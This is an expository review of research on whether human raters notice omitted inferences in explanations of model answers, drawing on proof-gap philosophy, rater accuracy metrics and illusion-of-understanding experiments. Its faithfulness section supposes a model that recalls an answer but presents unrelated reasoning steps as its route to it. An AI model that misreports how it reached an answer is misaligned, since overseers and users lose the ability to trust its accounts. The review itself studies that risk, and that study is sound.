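# How reliably human raters detect missing inferences in explanations of model answers

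## What a missing inference is and how its detection is measured

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually give reasons along with their answers. People use those reasons to decide whether to trust the answer, whether they are students checking a solution, doctors weighing a suggested diagnosis, or paid raters whose verdicts a company uses to compare models. An explanation may contain a false step, leave out a deduction that the conclusion needs, or consist of sound steps that had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Researchers have rarely deleted a needed step and asked people to find the gap, so most of what they know about missing deductions comes from related tasks, whose terms are easy to confuse.

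A short explanation of why a number is prime, meaning that only 1 and the number itself divide it, might read, "It is not divisible by 2, 3, 5, 7 or 11, so it is prime." For 127, this is a good argument, but it omits the reason that checking the primes up to 11 is enough. If 127 were the product of two smaller numbers, they could not both be larger than its square root, about 11.3, because their product would then be larger than 127. One of them would therefore be at most 11 and have a prime factor among 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11. None of these divides 127, so 127 is prime. The explanation reads just as smoothly for 221, which is also not divisible by any of these five primes, but 221 is 13 × 17. Its square root is about 14.9, so 13 needed to be checked too.

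The deduction about square roots is an omitted inference, meaning a deduction that the conclusion depends on but the explanation does not state. The gap is bridgeable for 127, because the omitted inference is valid and a reader with the right knowledge can supply it, but unbridgeable for 221, because no valid inference leads from the stated facts to the conclusion. A reader cannot tell from the wording which kind of gap it is.

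A restatement is emptier than either because it contains no inference at all. For example, "127 is prime because it has no other divisors" repeats the definition of a prime number after "because". The sentence is also true, so a reader who checks it for false statements will find none.

### Warrants

A warrant is the justification that lets a reader pass from one statement to the next. The term comes from Stephen Toulmin's book *The Uses of Argument* (1958). *Toulmin's Warrants* (Hitchcock, 2002) explains it through the questions a challenger might ask someone who makes a claim. The answer to "What do you have to go on?" is the grounds, which here are the five failed divisions, and the answer to "How do you get there?" is the warrant. In Toulmin's own example, the claim is that Harry is a British subject, the ground is that he was born in Bermuda, and the warrant is that people born in Bermuda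 are generally British subjects.

Hitchcock insists that a warrant is a general rule and not a hidden premise about the case at hand. The distinction matters for anyone checking explanations, because a reader can make any argument formally valid by adding the premise "if the stated facts hold, then the conclusion holds". For example, adding "if none of those five primes divides 221, then 221 is prime" makes the bad argument valid in form, and a hurried reader may grant that premise. The same assumption is much easier to test when put as a general rule, "any number that none of the five divides is prime", which is false because 169 is 13 × 13. In the later paper *Inference Claims* (2017), Hitchcock argues that a conclusion follows only if some acceptable general rule covers the step.

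More than one such rule exists for 127. The square-root theorem works, and so does the narrower rule that every number from 2 to 168 is prime if none of the five primes divides it. Hitchcock thinks this is normal. When nobody can ask the author which rule they used, he suggests asking how one *might* reach the conclusion, and whether any of the possible rules is well established.

A correct answer can have an incomplete explanation. The number 223 is prime, but the five divisions do not prove it because 13 remains untested. A rater who looks up the answer will find nothing wrong. Dividing 223 by 13 would repair the explanation, but it would add a new fact rather than draw an inference from the existing ones.

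### Why completeness depends on the reader

Requiring explanations to leave nothing out fails even in mathematics, where the requirement is most likely to work. Hamami's *Mathematical Rigor, Proof Gap and the Validity of Mathematical Inference* considers several definitions of a gap in a proof. If a gap is any step without an explicit formal derivation, then most ordinary proofs are full of gaps that no mathematician would recognise as such. If a gap is a step for which no formal derivation *can* exist, then far too few steps count as gaps. For example, researchers have formally derived the prime number theorem, a deep result about how primes thin out, from basic axioms, so a "proof" that lists the axioms and then states the theorem would have no gap under this definition.

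What counts as a gap depends on what readers can be expected to supply, and that changes over time. Hamami gives the example of Euclid's proofs. For some two thousand years, readers accepted inferences read off from the diagrams, but modern mathematicians count the same inferences as gaps.

Hamami also takes over a classification from the philosopher Don Fallis, which sorts gaps by what the author did:

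- An *enthymematic* gap is one where the author has the full argument in mind and leaves part of it unstated, often because readers can rebuild it from shared background knowledge.
- An *inferential* gap is one where the argument the author has in mind is not a proof.
- An *untraversed* gap is one where the author never directly checked that the step follows.

The sentence about 127 has an enthymematic gap if its author knew the square-root rule, or an untraversed one if the author stopped at 11 out of habit, but the reader cannot tell which from the sentence alone.

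Andersen (2020), in *Acceptable gaps in mathematical proofs*, interviewed mathematicians about how they referee papers and found that they often leave gaps of the first sort on purpose, and that refereeing limits the number of certain kinds of gap. Experts also leave gaps unintentionally. *Mind the Gap* (2025), a paper on the worked solutions that developers use to train models, observes that experts skip steps that seem trivial to them but that learners cannot reconstruct. It defines a chain of reasoning as complete if every transition between adjacent steps is both logically sound and sufficiently detailed. Whether a transition is sufficiently detailed depends on the reader, although its soundness does not.

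People who write checking instructions face the same difficulty. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, had a model check proofs for problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. They told it to separate critical errors, which break the argument, from justification gaps, where the conclusion may be right but the argument is incomplete. A proof fails if it has a major gap that nobody can repair. They concede that minor gaps may not be well defined, since one person may see a gap where another sees a "concise argument", and their checker sometimes reported gaps that mathematicians would not count. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) gives a model a list of warning signs, such as "it is clear that" before a non-trivial result, or "by induction"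 with no induction carried out. The model must then judge whether the step would need more justification in a competition submission, which is a sensible test because it specifies an audience. The phrases are weaker evidence, since "it is clear that" can precede a bridgeable gap as easily as an unbridgeable one, and a search for such phrases would miss the "so" in the prime example.

An explanation is complete when it contains every inference its intended reader needs. The explanation for 127 is complete for a number theorist but incomplete for most twelve-year-olds, and the explanation for 221 is useful to neither.

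### What the reader has to do

In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock break line-by-line checking into three tasks. The reader must notice that a step needs a warrant, work out which warrant the author intended, and judge whether that warrant is valid. Their eye-tracking data suggest that mathematicians put more effort than undergraduates into working out unstated warrants.

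With 221, a reader can go wrong at any of these points. One reader sees five divisions and a "so" and doesn't notice that anything is missing. Another asks why the list stops at 11 but can't come up with the square-root rule. A third knows the rule but forgets to check whether 13 is below the square root of 221. These failures have different remedies. Subject knowledge should help the second reader a lot, but it should help the first only if it also prompts them to ask why the list stops at 11.

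Even experts do not always work through the tasks in order. Inglis and Alcock describe an earlier study in which mathematicians sometimes bridged a gap with examples or their own informal argument instead of a deduction. This often works well enough, but it can mislead. A reader who tests the claim about the five primes on 113, 131, 137 and 139 will find that all four are prime, and may then believe a rule that fails at 169.

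The reader's purpose matters too. Someone who reads a proof to understand it starts by assuming it is valid, because they trust its author or source, and tries to make sense of it, whereas someone checking the proof cannot assume this. Inglis and Alcock cite earlier work arguing that these two kinds of reader may behave considerably differently. The same distinction plausibly applies to explanations from a chatbot, which most people presumably read to learn the answer.

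### Completeness and faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if the reasons it states are the ones that produced the model's answer, which is a separate question from whether those reasons support the answer. Suppose a model recalls from its training text that 127 is prime, then writes out the five divisions as its explanation. The argument is good, but the explanation is unfaithful because the model didn't use the divisions to reach its answer. Suppose another model tests 221 against the same five primes, stops at 11, concludes that 221 is prime, and reports those steps. This explanation is faithful even though its reasons don't support the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about wrong answers in general, that an explanation can accurately reflect the reasoning that led to the error.

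A careful reader can in principle find the gap in the 221 argument, since everything needed to expose it is on the page or in a textbook, but cannot tell from the text that the first model relied on memory. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers use indirect tests, which rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. It would therefore be unfair to blame raters for missing an unfaithful explanation when the text contained no sign of it.

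Plausibility is how convincing a human reader finds an explanation. A plausible explanation is not necessarily complete or faithful. Plausibility also varies with the reader. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which may convince a layperson, while a doctor may spot the flawed reasoning.

A rater may be reading a reasoning trace, a summary of one, or an after-the-fact explanation. A reasoning trace is the step-by-step text that a model generates before its answer. Products often show only a summary of the trace, so an inference missing from the summary may be present in the trace. A model writes an after-the-fact explanation once it has answered, for instance because the user asked "why?". All three can look like a record of how the model arrived at its answer.

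Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, argue that even the full trace is the wrong place to look for such a record. A model generates text in small pieces called tokens, and only the text so far carries over from one token to the next. They compare this to a person whose memory is wiped every ten seconds and who can add one word to a whiteboard each time. The person would write down whatever the next round needs and leave much of the calculation off the board. In their numerical example, a program can use the earlier numbers in the sequence 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 to compute 42, but the list does not reveal the formula. An outsider may find a valid route from the written steps to the answer, but the program may have taken a different one.

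Levy and colleagues go further and treat it as settled that traces are not faithful explanations, which seems too strong as a blanket claim. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own answers helped other models predict the explaining models' behavior on related inputs. In the best cases, the explanations corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions, so they contain at least some information about what drives the answers.

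### Hits and false alarms

To measure how well people notice gaps, an experimenter needs explanations already known to have gaps or not. The usual method is to plant a flaw, either an error or an omission. *Mind the Gap* describes a way to create omissions, although its purpose was to train a model, not to test people. The researchers took complete step-by-step solutions, deleted one to three steps from most of them, always kept the final step, and left about a fifth intact. A test of human raters also needs intact items, because without them a rater who sees gaps can't be distinguished from one who objects to everything.

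However, deleting a step from a sound argument always leaves a bridgeable gap, since the deleted step would bridge it. To create an unbridgeable gap, the experimenter has to change the argument, for example by replacing 127 with 221. A rater who passes a text with a deleted step may have filled it in correctly and without effort. This should count as a failure if raters were told to flag every unstated step, but not if they were told to flag only those that ruin the argument.

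Two numbers describe a rater's performance. The hit rate is the share of flawed explanations that the rater flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound explanations that the rater flags. In a hypothetical set of 100 explanations, 20 of which have gaps, a rater with a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10% would flag 12 of those 20 and 8 of the 80 sound ones.

| | Rater flags it | Rater passes it | Total |
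|---|---|---|---|
| Has a gap | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Has no gap | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The rater flags 20 of the 100 explanations, and 12 of those have gaps. Of the 80 that pass, 8 also have gaps. The rater therefore gives the right verdict on 84 explanations, but a person who passed all 100 without reading them would be right on 80.

How often a flag is correct also depends on how common gaps are. If only 50 explanations in 1,000 have gaps, the same rater flags 30 of those and 95 of the 950 sound ones. About three flags in four are then wrong, even though the rater's ability hasn't changed.

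Either rate can be misleading on its own. *Hard2Verify* (2025) collected model-written answers to very hard mathematics problems, with human verdicts on each step, and tested models as checkers. These checkers tended to accept the vast majority of steps, so they raised few false alarms but also caught few of the bad steps. In one solution, a model asserted a general equality but proved it only for a single input. The human annotators caught the gap, but a relatively strong open-source checker accepted the step.

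Counting correct verdicts can overstate detection. Weber (2008) describes an earlier study in which 13 undergraduate mathematics majors judged a flawed proof. Six rejected it, but only two did so for legitimate mathematical reasons. The hit rate is 46% if all rejections count and 15% if only those two do. Experiments that ask raters to say where the problem lies therefore measure detection much better than those that collect only a yes or no.

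Experts sometimes disagree about the right verdict. Inglis and Alcock did not count "correct" responses because the validity of some of their proofs was contestable. Their 12 mathematicians split six to six on whether one short proof was valid, and one of them thought it was probably valid but had a lot of hidden assumptions. Inglis and Alcock offer two explanations for such splits. Some experts may have missed a problem that others saw, which would be a failure of detection, or the experts may hold different standards for how much an author can leave out, which would not.

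When the truth is unknown or hard to establish, agreement with other raters is a poor substitute for it. If nine of ten raters pass the 221 explanation and the tenth finds the gap by working out 13 × 17, scoring against the majority makes the tenth the worst rater. Two raters like the one in the worked case would agree on 76% of the explanations if they erred independently, while two people who passed everything unread would agree on all of them.

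Readers' satisfaction ratings mostly measure how plausible an explanation seems. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people often found models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong, and warn that this may make errors harder to detect. Those studies concern wrong answers rather than omitted steps, but a gap that readers don't notice probably wouldn't lower their satisfaction.

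Confidence ratings have a similar problem. Inglis and Alcock asked participants to rate their certainty after each verdict, from a total guess to complete certainty. A reader who never wondered why the list stops at 11 has no reason to give a low rating. These ratings can help measure detection only if they are higher for right verdicts than for wrong ones, and checking that requires already knowing which verdicts were right.

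## Experiments on how well people judge their own understanding

A rater who feels that an explanation is clear has little reason to look for a gap in it. According to Ylikoski's summary in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science* (2009), the psychologist Frank Keil thinks that people take this feeling as a sign that they know enough to get by and can stop searching. People need some such signal because nobody has time to understand everything thoroughly, but it can come too early.

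Ylikoski treats understanding as an ability, distinct from the feeling of clarity, which can occur without it. Someone who understands a thing can draw correct inferences about it, including what would happen if circumstances were different. By this standard, a reader understands why the five divisions prove that 127 is prime only if they can also explain why the same divisions don't settle whether 221 is prime.

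Walters, Fernbach and colleagues (2015), in *Known Unknowns*, propose that people are often overconfident because they neglect evidence that is unknown or missing, whereas earlier accounts blamed a biased reading of the evidence people do have. If they are right, a missing inference may be especially unlikely to make readers doubt that they understand an explanation, because it gives them nothing to question, as a false statement would.

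Psychologists have mostly tested people's sense of understanding by asking them how well they understand something and then making them demonstrate it. These experiments expose gaps in a person's own knowledge rather than in a text they are reading, so a lower self-rating does not mean that the person has found a gap in a text.

### Rating, explaining and rating again

Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, gave the illusion of explanatory depth its name. The term refers to people's tendency to rate their understanding of how something works higher than their attempt to explain it bears out. Their procedure, which later researchers have copied with variations, goes like this:

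1. Participants learn to use a seven-point scale. Wilson, in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, describes the training, which uses a crossbow to illustrate what low, middling and high understanding look like.
2. They rate how well they understand a long list of things, such as zippers and can openers. *Understanding, fast and shallow* puts the number at 48.
3. They write a step-by-step causal explanation of how one of these things works, and rate their understanding of it again. They do this for four of the 48.
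4. They answer a diagnostic question that experts consider central to understanding the device, then rate themselves once more. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, give the example of a cylinder lock, where the question is how to pick it.
5. They read a short but thorough expert explanation and, in light of it, rate how much they had known at the start.

Ylikoski reports a strong drop at each re-rating across several studies, and says that the participants were often shocked by their own ignorance.

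The drop in self-ratings after people write an explanation is well known, but the later drops matter at least as much for anyone who checks explanations. People who had just struggled to explain something still overrated their knowledge until a pointed question or an expert's account gave them something to compare it with. This suggests that raters who try to explain an answer in their own words will notice some problems, and that a good question or a reference solution will reveal more. Repetition may account for part of the later drops, though, since self-ratings fall slightly the second time people are asked, even when they explain nothing in between.

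Other researchers have found the basic effect in larger samples. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found it for devices in a project of three preregistered studies with 607 participants in total. *Revealing the Illusion of Explanatory Depth Can Hinder Persuasion* replicated the drop for political policies with many more participants than earlier studies.

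The effect can be small. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) reports three online experiments in which participants' average rating of their understanding of the thing they had explained fell by 0.2 to 0.4 points on the seven-point scale. The experiments left out the crossbow training, the diagnostic question and the expert explanation, so they don't measure how far ratings fall over the full procedure. They show that one attempt at explaining barely changes most people's opinion of their own understanding.

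Wilson mentions the statistical objection that extreme ratings tend to move toward the average when people repeat them. They do, but high ratings come down and low ones come up, so this regression alone should not lower the average unless the experimenters had picked out items that people rated unusually high.

### Why facts, recipes and stories are different

People are much better at judging other kinds of knowledge. Rozenblit and Keil also tested facts (such as the names of capital cities), procedures (such as how to bake something) and narratives (such as film plots). Ylikoski describes people's ratings of these as quite well calibrated. *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing* (Silk-Eglit and Kurtz, 2011), which sets out to question the usual reading of the illusion, describes it as absent for procedures and greatly diminished for facts and narratives.

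Keil suggests four causes, and Ylikoski goes through them:

- People confuse what they have in their heads with what they could work out if the object were in front of them.
- They confuse levels of explanation. Someone who knows that brakes stop a car feels they know how brakes stop a car.
- They have little idea in advance of what a finished explanation would contain, which makes it hard to test themselves.
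- They rarely give explanations, so they have few past failures to learn from.

The third cause, that explanations have no clear test of completeness, best fits the finding that people judge their knowledge of facts and recipes more accurately than their understanding of how things work. Someone asked for the capital of Peru either comes up with a name or doesn't, and someone who knows a recipe can go through the steps, but someone asked how a lock works has no such checklist. A rater who reads a model's explanation without a reference solution has the same problem, because they need some idea of what should be there to notice that something is missing.

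The second cause may be more dangerous with written arguments. The explanation for 127 gives a series of steps, which are to divide by 2, by 3, and so on. Most adults can judge quite accurately whether they could do those divisions, but they can answer that easy question in place of the harder one about how the argument works, which is whether they know why the divisions are *enough*. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* describes a similar substitution for devices, where people may mistake knowing how to operate a device for knowing how its parts produce its behavior. It points out that "How does this work?" is ambiguous. Someone trying to pair a phone with a speaker wants to know which buttons to press, not how short-range radio works. "Do you understand this solution?" is ambiguous in much the same way.

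Some evidence suggests that the drop in self-ratings tracks real shortcomings in what people write. Wilson reports that in earlier work with Marsh, ratings fell further for people whose explanations had fewer causal links. How complete people thought their explanations were also predicted the size of the drop. This is the closest the self-rating studies come to measuring missing steps, and those steps were missing from the participants' own explanations.

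### Readers of texts with something missing or contradictory

In *Realizing That You Don't Understand*, Markman (1977) gave children in grades one to three instructions for a card game and a magic trick, with essential information left out. In the card game, players turned over cards and looked to see who had the "special" card, but the instructions never explained what made a card special. An experimenter then asked increasingly pointed questions to find out when the child would notice. The third-graders tended to notice fairly soon, but many of the first-graders saw no problem until they had to repeat the instructions or try to play. Markman attributed this to the younger children listening without carrying out the instructions in their minds.

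Her study is a rare case in which experimenters deliberately left something out, but she omitted a fact about the game rather than a deduction. Children could not have worked out by reasoning which card was special. Adults reading a chatbot's explanation also differ from six-year-olds, so how often her participants noticed the omission is weak evidence about adult raters.

Trying to play the game helped her youngest participants, but this remedy may also work less well on arguments. A child who tries to play gets stuck because the next move depends on the missing rule. Someone who works through the explanation for 221 doesn't get stuck, because all five divisions leave a remainder, as stated, and the next line gives the conclusion. To find the gap, the reader has to ask what justifies the word "so", just as the children had to ask what "special" meant, but nothing in the stated steps prompts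 that question. Training readers to explain each line of a proof to themselves is one attempt to prompt it.

Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982), in *The Illusion of Knowing*, asked college students to read short expository texts and look for contradictions. Even when the contradictory sentences were next to each other, the students frequently missed the contradiction and still rated their comprehension as high. The researchers called this the illusion of knowing, which they defined as the belief that one has understood when comprehension has failed.

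This design has an advantage over most of the self-rating work because the experimenters planted the flaws, so they knew which readers had missed them and could compare each failure with that reader's rating. Some readers gave high ratings even though they had missed the flaw. The students also knew that they were looking for contradictions, so they had more warning than most chatbot users get.

However, the planted flaws were contradictions, so the experiment didn't directly test whether readers notice omitted inferences. A reader can find a contradiction by comparing two sentences on the page, but to find an omission they have to supply the missing inference themselves. This is some reason to expect readers to do no better with omissions, though it's an extrapolation. Omissions are also often harmless when the reader can fill them in, whereas two sentences that contradict each other can't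 both be true.

Good presentation can make people overestimate their understanding even more. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* reviews research suggesting that learners are particularly prone to this when somebody explains things to them, as in an online video. In physics, they may wrongly assume that understanding what they can observe means they also understand the underlying mechanism. Someone who reads a model's fluent explanation is in a similar situation, because they follow an account without having to produce one themselves.

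### What formal training does to the feeling

Fisher and Keil (2016), in *The Curse of Expertise*, tested whether people who have studied a subject know what they don't know about it. They asked participants to estimate how well they could explain various topics and then had them write full explanations. Knowing more about an area made participants more confident that they could explain things in it, but this confidence was often unwarranted, and they were surprised by how little they could write.

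People with more education accurately judged how well they could explain topics they knew from everyday life, but similarly educated participants overrated their ability to explain topics from their own college major. A third experiment found that this happened because people remembered learning the material but didn't recognise how much of the detail they had since forgotten.

Suppose a mathematics graduate last used the square-root rule ten years ago. Reading the argument from the five divisions, they remember that there is a good reason to stop early and feel sure they could state it if asked. They feel equally sure whether the number is 127 or 221. The graduate has done the first of the tasks that Inglis and Alcock describe, noticing that the step needs a warrant, but has skipped the other two because they think they could supply the warrant. Fisher and Keil did not test people on other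 people's explanations, so this is a conjecture about how their result would carry over. If it is right, trained readers would be especially likely to accept an unbridgeable gap that looks like a bridgeable one they once knew how to fill.

The result is probably weaker for people who use the knowledge every week. A college major can be decades in the past, and if forgetting is the cause, a working number theorist should be affected much less than one who has left the field. A degree in the subject is therefore a weaker qualification for raters than it seems, and recent practice is a better one.

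Ylikoski argues that working scientists are also prone to the illusion, though he offers this as a set of hypotheses, not a finding. Scientific journals give detailed guidance on presenting data and methods but none on presenting explanations, which often end up vague or implicit in the discussion section. Scientists at the frontier also can't check their explanations against an expert's, as Rozenblit and Keil had their participants do at the end. And because scientists specialize so narrowly, they constantly have to judge work outside their specialty, which they do by indirect signs such as reputation. A specialist rating a model's answer in a neighbouring field would have the same problem, without the usual kind of track record to go by.

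### Explaining one thing and doubting another

The usual interpretation of the illusion is that people discover gaps in their knowledge of a particular thing by writing an explanation of it. Meyers and colleagues call this the specificity principle, and tested it by asking participants to rate how well they understood six things, explain one of them, and then rate all six again. If the principle is right, someone who has failed to explain a zipper should lower their rating for zippers but not for helicopters.

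In the first experiment, all six items were mechanical devices. The second added a comparison group that explained nothing and instead typed out a dull description of a bedroom. It also told participants from the start that "understanding" meant being able to state how each step causes the next in one continuous chain, so that nobody would change their idea of the word halfway through. The third mixed devices with natural phenomena, such as how snow forms, and political questions, such as how trade with China affects the average American. The average ratings before and after were:

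| | Thing the participant explained | Things the participant did not explain | Ratings by people who only copied a text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (240 people) | 3.99 → 3.60 | 3.99 → 3.45 | no such group |
| Experiment 2 (327 people) | 3.47 → 3.11 | 3.47 → 3.03 | 3.56 → 3.37 |
| Experiment 3 (264 people) | 4.07 → 3.86 | 4.01 → 3.59 | 4.10 → 3.95 |

Ratings of the unexplained items fell at least as far as ratings of the explained one. Meyers and colleagues warn against concluding that explaining a different item works better, because the pattern varied from item to item. The copying group, which explained nothing, also lowered its ratings, by about half as much as the others in the second experiment. In the third, ratings of the explained item fell by 0.21 points and the copying group's ratings fell by 0.15, so explaining that particular item accounts for very little of the drop.

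Two items in the third experiment fit the usual reading especially poorly. People who explained how a speedometer works then rated their understanding of speedometers higher but their understanding of everything else lower, and the same happened with snow. If their ratings reflect what they discovered, the other ratings didn't fall because people had found a gap in their understanding of the thing they had just explained. Meyers and colleagues also cite unpublished work by Roeder and Nelson in which explaining how to boil an egg, which most people can do well, lowered people's ratings of their understanding of other things.

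Meyers and colleagues consider two alternatives. One is that people hold separate illusions about separate things, and a failure with one makes them humbler about the rest. The other is that people are generally overconfident, with no special illusion about explanations, and any such exercise reduces that overconfidence. Their data do not distinguish between the two. Testing people on procedures could, because people in the original studies did not seem to have the illusion about procedures.

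Two features of these experiments make the results less certain. Participants re-rated all six items on one page, which Wilson thinks encouraged them to compare the explained item with the others. In the original procedure, they re-rated each item separately, straight after explaining it. The groups in the second and third experiments were unequal in size, which suggests that more people dropped out when they had to write an explanation, and those who stayed may have been more reflective. Meyers and colleagues reply that the effect was smaller in the third experiment even though dropout seemed worse. This is some reassurance, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that dropout affected the results.

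Wilson's own experiment avoided part of the problem by having participants explain six devices and re-rate their understanding of twelve. She expected ratings to fall less for the unexplained devices than for the explained ones, but they fell more. In a second experiment, some of the effect lasted a week, including for devices that were new to the participants, although Meyers and colleagues had guessed that any such effect would be short-lived. *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, a University of Waterloo thesis, examined the question in six preregistered experiments, and participants again consistently lowered their ratings. The evidence that the effect spreads to unrelated things therefore looks fairly solid, though the cause of the spread is unclear.

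Self-ratings are less useful for detecting gaps if they all drop together, because the drop doesn't show the rater where to look. Consider the hypothetical rater who flagged 12 of 20 explanations with gaps and 8 of 80 sound ones. Suppose failing to explain zippers makes this rater so cautious that they also flag a random quarter of the explanations they would have passed. They catch 2 more gaps and wrongly flag 18 more sound explanations. Their hit rate rises from 60% to 70%, but their false-alarm rate rises from 10% to 32.5%, and only 14 of their 40 flags are correct.

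It is also unclear how people respond to others' arguments once they are humbler about their own understanding. In earlier work that Meyers and colleagues describe, participants who had failed to explain an economic issue shifted their opinion more toward the consensus of economists than toward that of the general public. Explaining something unrelated, such as how a helicopter takes off, had the same effect. *Revealing the Illusion of Explanatory Depth Can Hinder Persuasion* predicted that a persuasive argument would have more impact on people who had first tried to explain the policy, but found that it had less. The two results may be compatible, since deferring to experts is different from being persuaded by an argument. Neither result shows that people became better at telling good arguments from bad ones, which raters need to do.

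### Explanations from AI systems

People overrate their understanding more when they believe the knowledge is easy to access. Wilson describes experiments in which participants rated their understanding of made-up phenomena higher when told that scientists understood the phenomena and that the information was easily accessible. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts the same effect from search engines and AI, and adds that readers may mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one. An AI system that explains its own answers seems likely to encourage both errors.

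Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the illusion in users of an older kind of AI explanation that consists of numbers rather than prose. Participants with no technical background played private lenders on a fictional lending platform. They saw 16 loan requests, each with a prediction of how likely the borrower was to miss a payment. The predictions came from a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees (here, 100). For each request, colored shading showed how much each of seven applicant features raised or lowered the prediction.

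The shading came from Shapley values, which divide the difference between the average prediction and one applicant's prediction among that applicant's features. The values always add up to that difference, but they don't show how the features combine. Suppose a model predicts a 60% risk for applicants who both have a bad credit record and are self-employed, and 20% for everyone else. If half of all applicants have each trait, independently of the other, the average prediction is 30%. For someone with both traits, the explanation divides the extra 30 points equally, so the bad record gets 15. A bad record adds nothing to the predicted risk of an applicant who isn't self-employed, but a reader will naturally conclude from this explanation that it adds about 15 points to anyone's.

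Chromik and colleagues expected such explanations to make people feel that they understood the system, and expected that feeling to weaken under examination. They studied 40 participants in moderated sessions and then 107 crowd workers without a moderator. Perceived understanding fell when it was examined, and the researchers concluded that non-technical users fall for the illusion of understanding. The participants had overrated their grasp of the whole model, which they had pieced together from explanations of single cases. This differs from missing a step in an argument, but in both cases the reader supplies a general rule that the text never stated and doesn't notice doing so.

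Technical training may not prevent this. Chromik and colleagues cite a study in which even data scientists and machine-learning engineers took the output of explanation tools at face value and failed to use it to find problems. In another study they cite, users did not question explanations of single predictions even when the researchers provoked them to.

*Overconfidence without Understanding* reports an experiment in which 102 university students predicted how well they could explain the answers to four questions. Before predicting, one group asked a custom version of ChatGPT for explanations and received answers that the researchers had controlled in advance. A second group received the same texts without a chatbot, and a third received no explanations. All three groups then wrote their own explanations and rated them.

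The gap between the prediction and the later self-rating was largest in the chatbot group. The second group had the same texts, so the difference must have come from getting the explanations from a chatbot, not from their wording. Perhaps the students felt that they had helped work out the answer, or perhaps they read less carefully. The experiment can't distinguish these two possibilities, and it had about 34 students per group if the split was even, so a replication would be useful.

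The study also measured the accuracy of the students' explanations independently of their self-ratings. Human coders and automatic text measures, including one of similarity in meaning, indicated that the chatbot group, besides being overconfident, wrote less accurate explanations than the group that had received the same texts directly. This is stronger evidence than a drop in self-ratings alone. But the experiment tested how well students could reproduce an explanation, and nobody asked them whether the chatbot's version had left anything out.

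## Experiments with circular and empty explanations

A restatement should be the easiest bad explanation to reject, because a reader only has to compare it with what it is meant to explain. Several groups of psychologists have asked people to rate how good restatements are as explanations. The restatements contained no supporting inference at all, so these experiments didn't test whether people notice one missing step in a longer argument. Readers who accept a restatement seem unlikely to do better at that task.

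### Circular explanations of psychological findings

For *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Weisberg, Keil and colleagues wrote good and circular explanations of 18 psychological findings. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", people's tendency to overestimate how many others know a fact they know themselves. Someone who knows that Hartford is the capital of Connecticut might guess that 80% of people know it when the true figure is 50%. The good explanation was that people have "trouble switching their point of view" and so project their own knowledge onto others. The circular one was that "subjects make more mistakes when they have to judge the knowledge of others", which restates only part of the finding and doesn't explain why people who know a fact guess too high rather than too low.

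Each explanation also came in a version with irrelevant neuroscience. For the curse of knowledge, the added text cited brain scans and attributed the effect to frontal lobe circuitry involved in self-knowledge. A reader learns where something happens in the brain, but not why the estimates go up.

Three groups rated how satisfying they found the explanations on a scale from −3 to 3: 81 lay people, 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts. All three groups rated the good explanations higher than the circular ones. *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) gives the original averages as 0.88 for good explanations and −0.28 for circular ones.

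Lay people and students rated circular explanations higher when the explanations included neuroscience. The experts did not, and they rated good explanations lower with neuroscience than without it.

In *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing* (2015), Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues pointed out a flaw in the wording of the explanations. In the versions without neuroscience, the restatement came straight after "this curse happens because", where it is easy to spot. In the versions with neuroscience, which were also longer, the frontal lobes came after "because" and the restatement moved to its own sentence. Lay readers may therefore have missed the circularity because of the sentence structure, regardless of their views on neuroscience. That would still matter for anyone checking a chatbot's prose, which can easily put a few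 sentences between a conclusion and its restatement.

To remove the problem, Fernandez-Duque and colleagues left the explanations unchanged and put the irrelevant neuroscience sentence at the end. They ran four experiments with 385 college students in total, and told the students that some explanations were more logically sound than others. In the first experiment, students rated good explanations 0.70 points higher than circular ones. Adding the neuroscience sentence raised ratings by 0.88 points, with about the same effect on good and circular explanations.

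### Lower ratings and narrower gaps

Researchers have found repeatedly that people rate circular explanations lower than good ones. They have found less consistently that irrelevant detail narrows the difference. The main studies all used scales with the same range, so their averages are roughly comparable:

| | Good minus circular or otherwise empty | Did irrelevant detail narrow the gap? |
|---|---|---|
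| Weisberg and colleagues | 1.16 | Yes |
| Fernandez-Duque and colleagues, four experiments | 0.54 to 0.80 | No |
| Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor, in *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect* | 1.23 | For crowd workers, not for undergraduates |
| Väth and colleagues, online study | 0.69 | No clear evidence |

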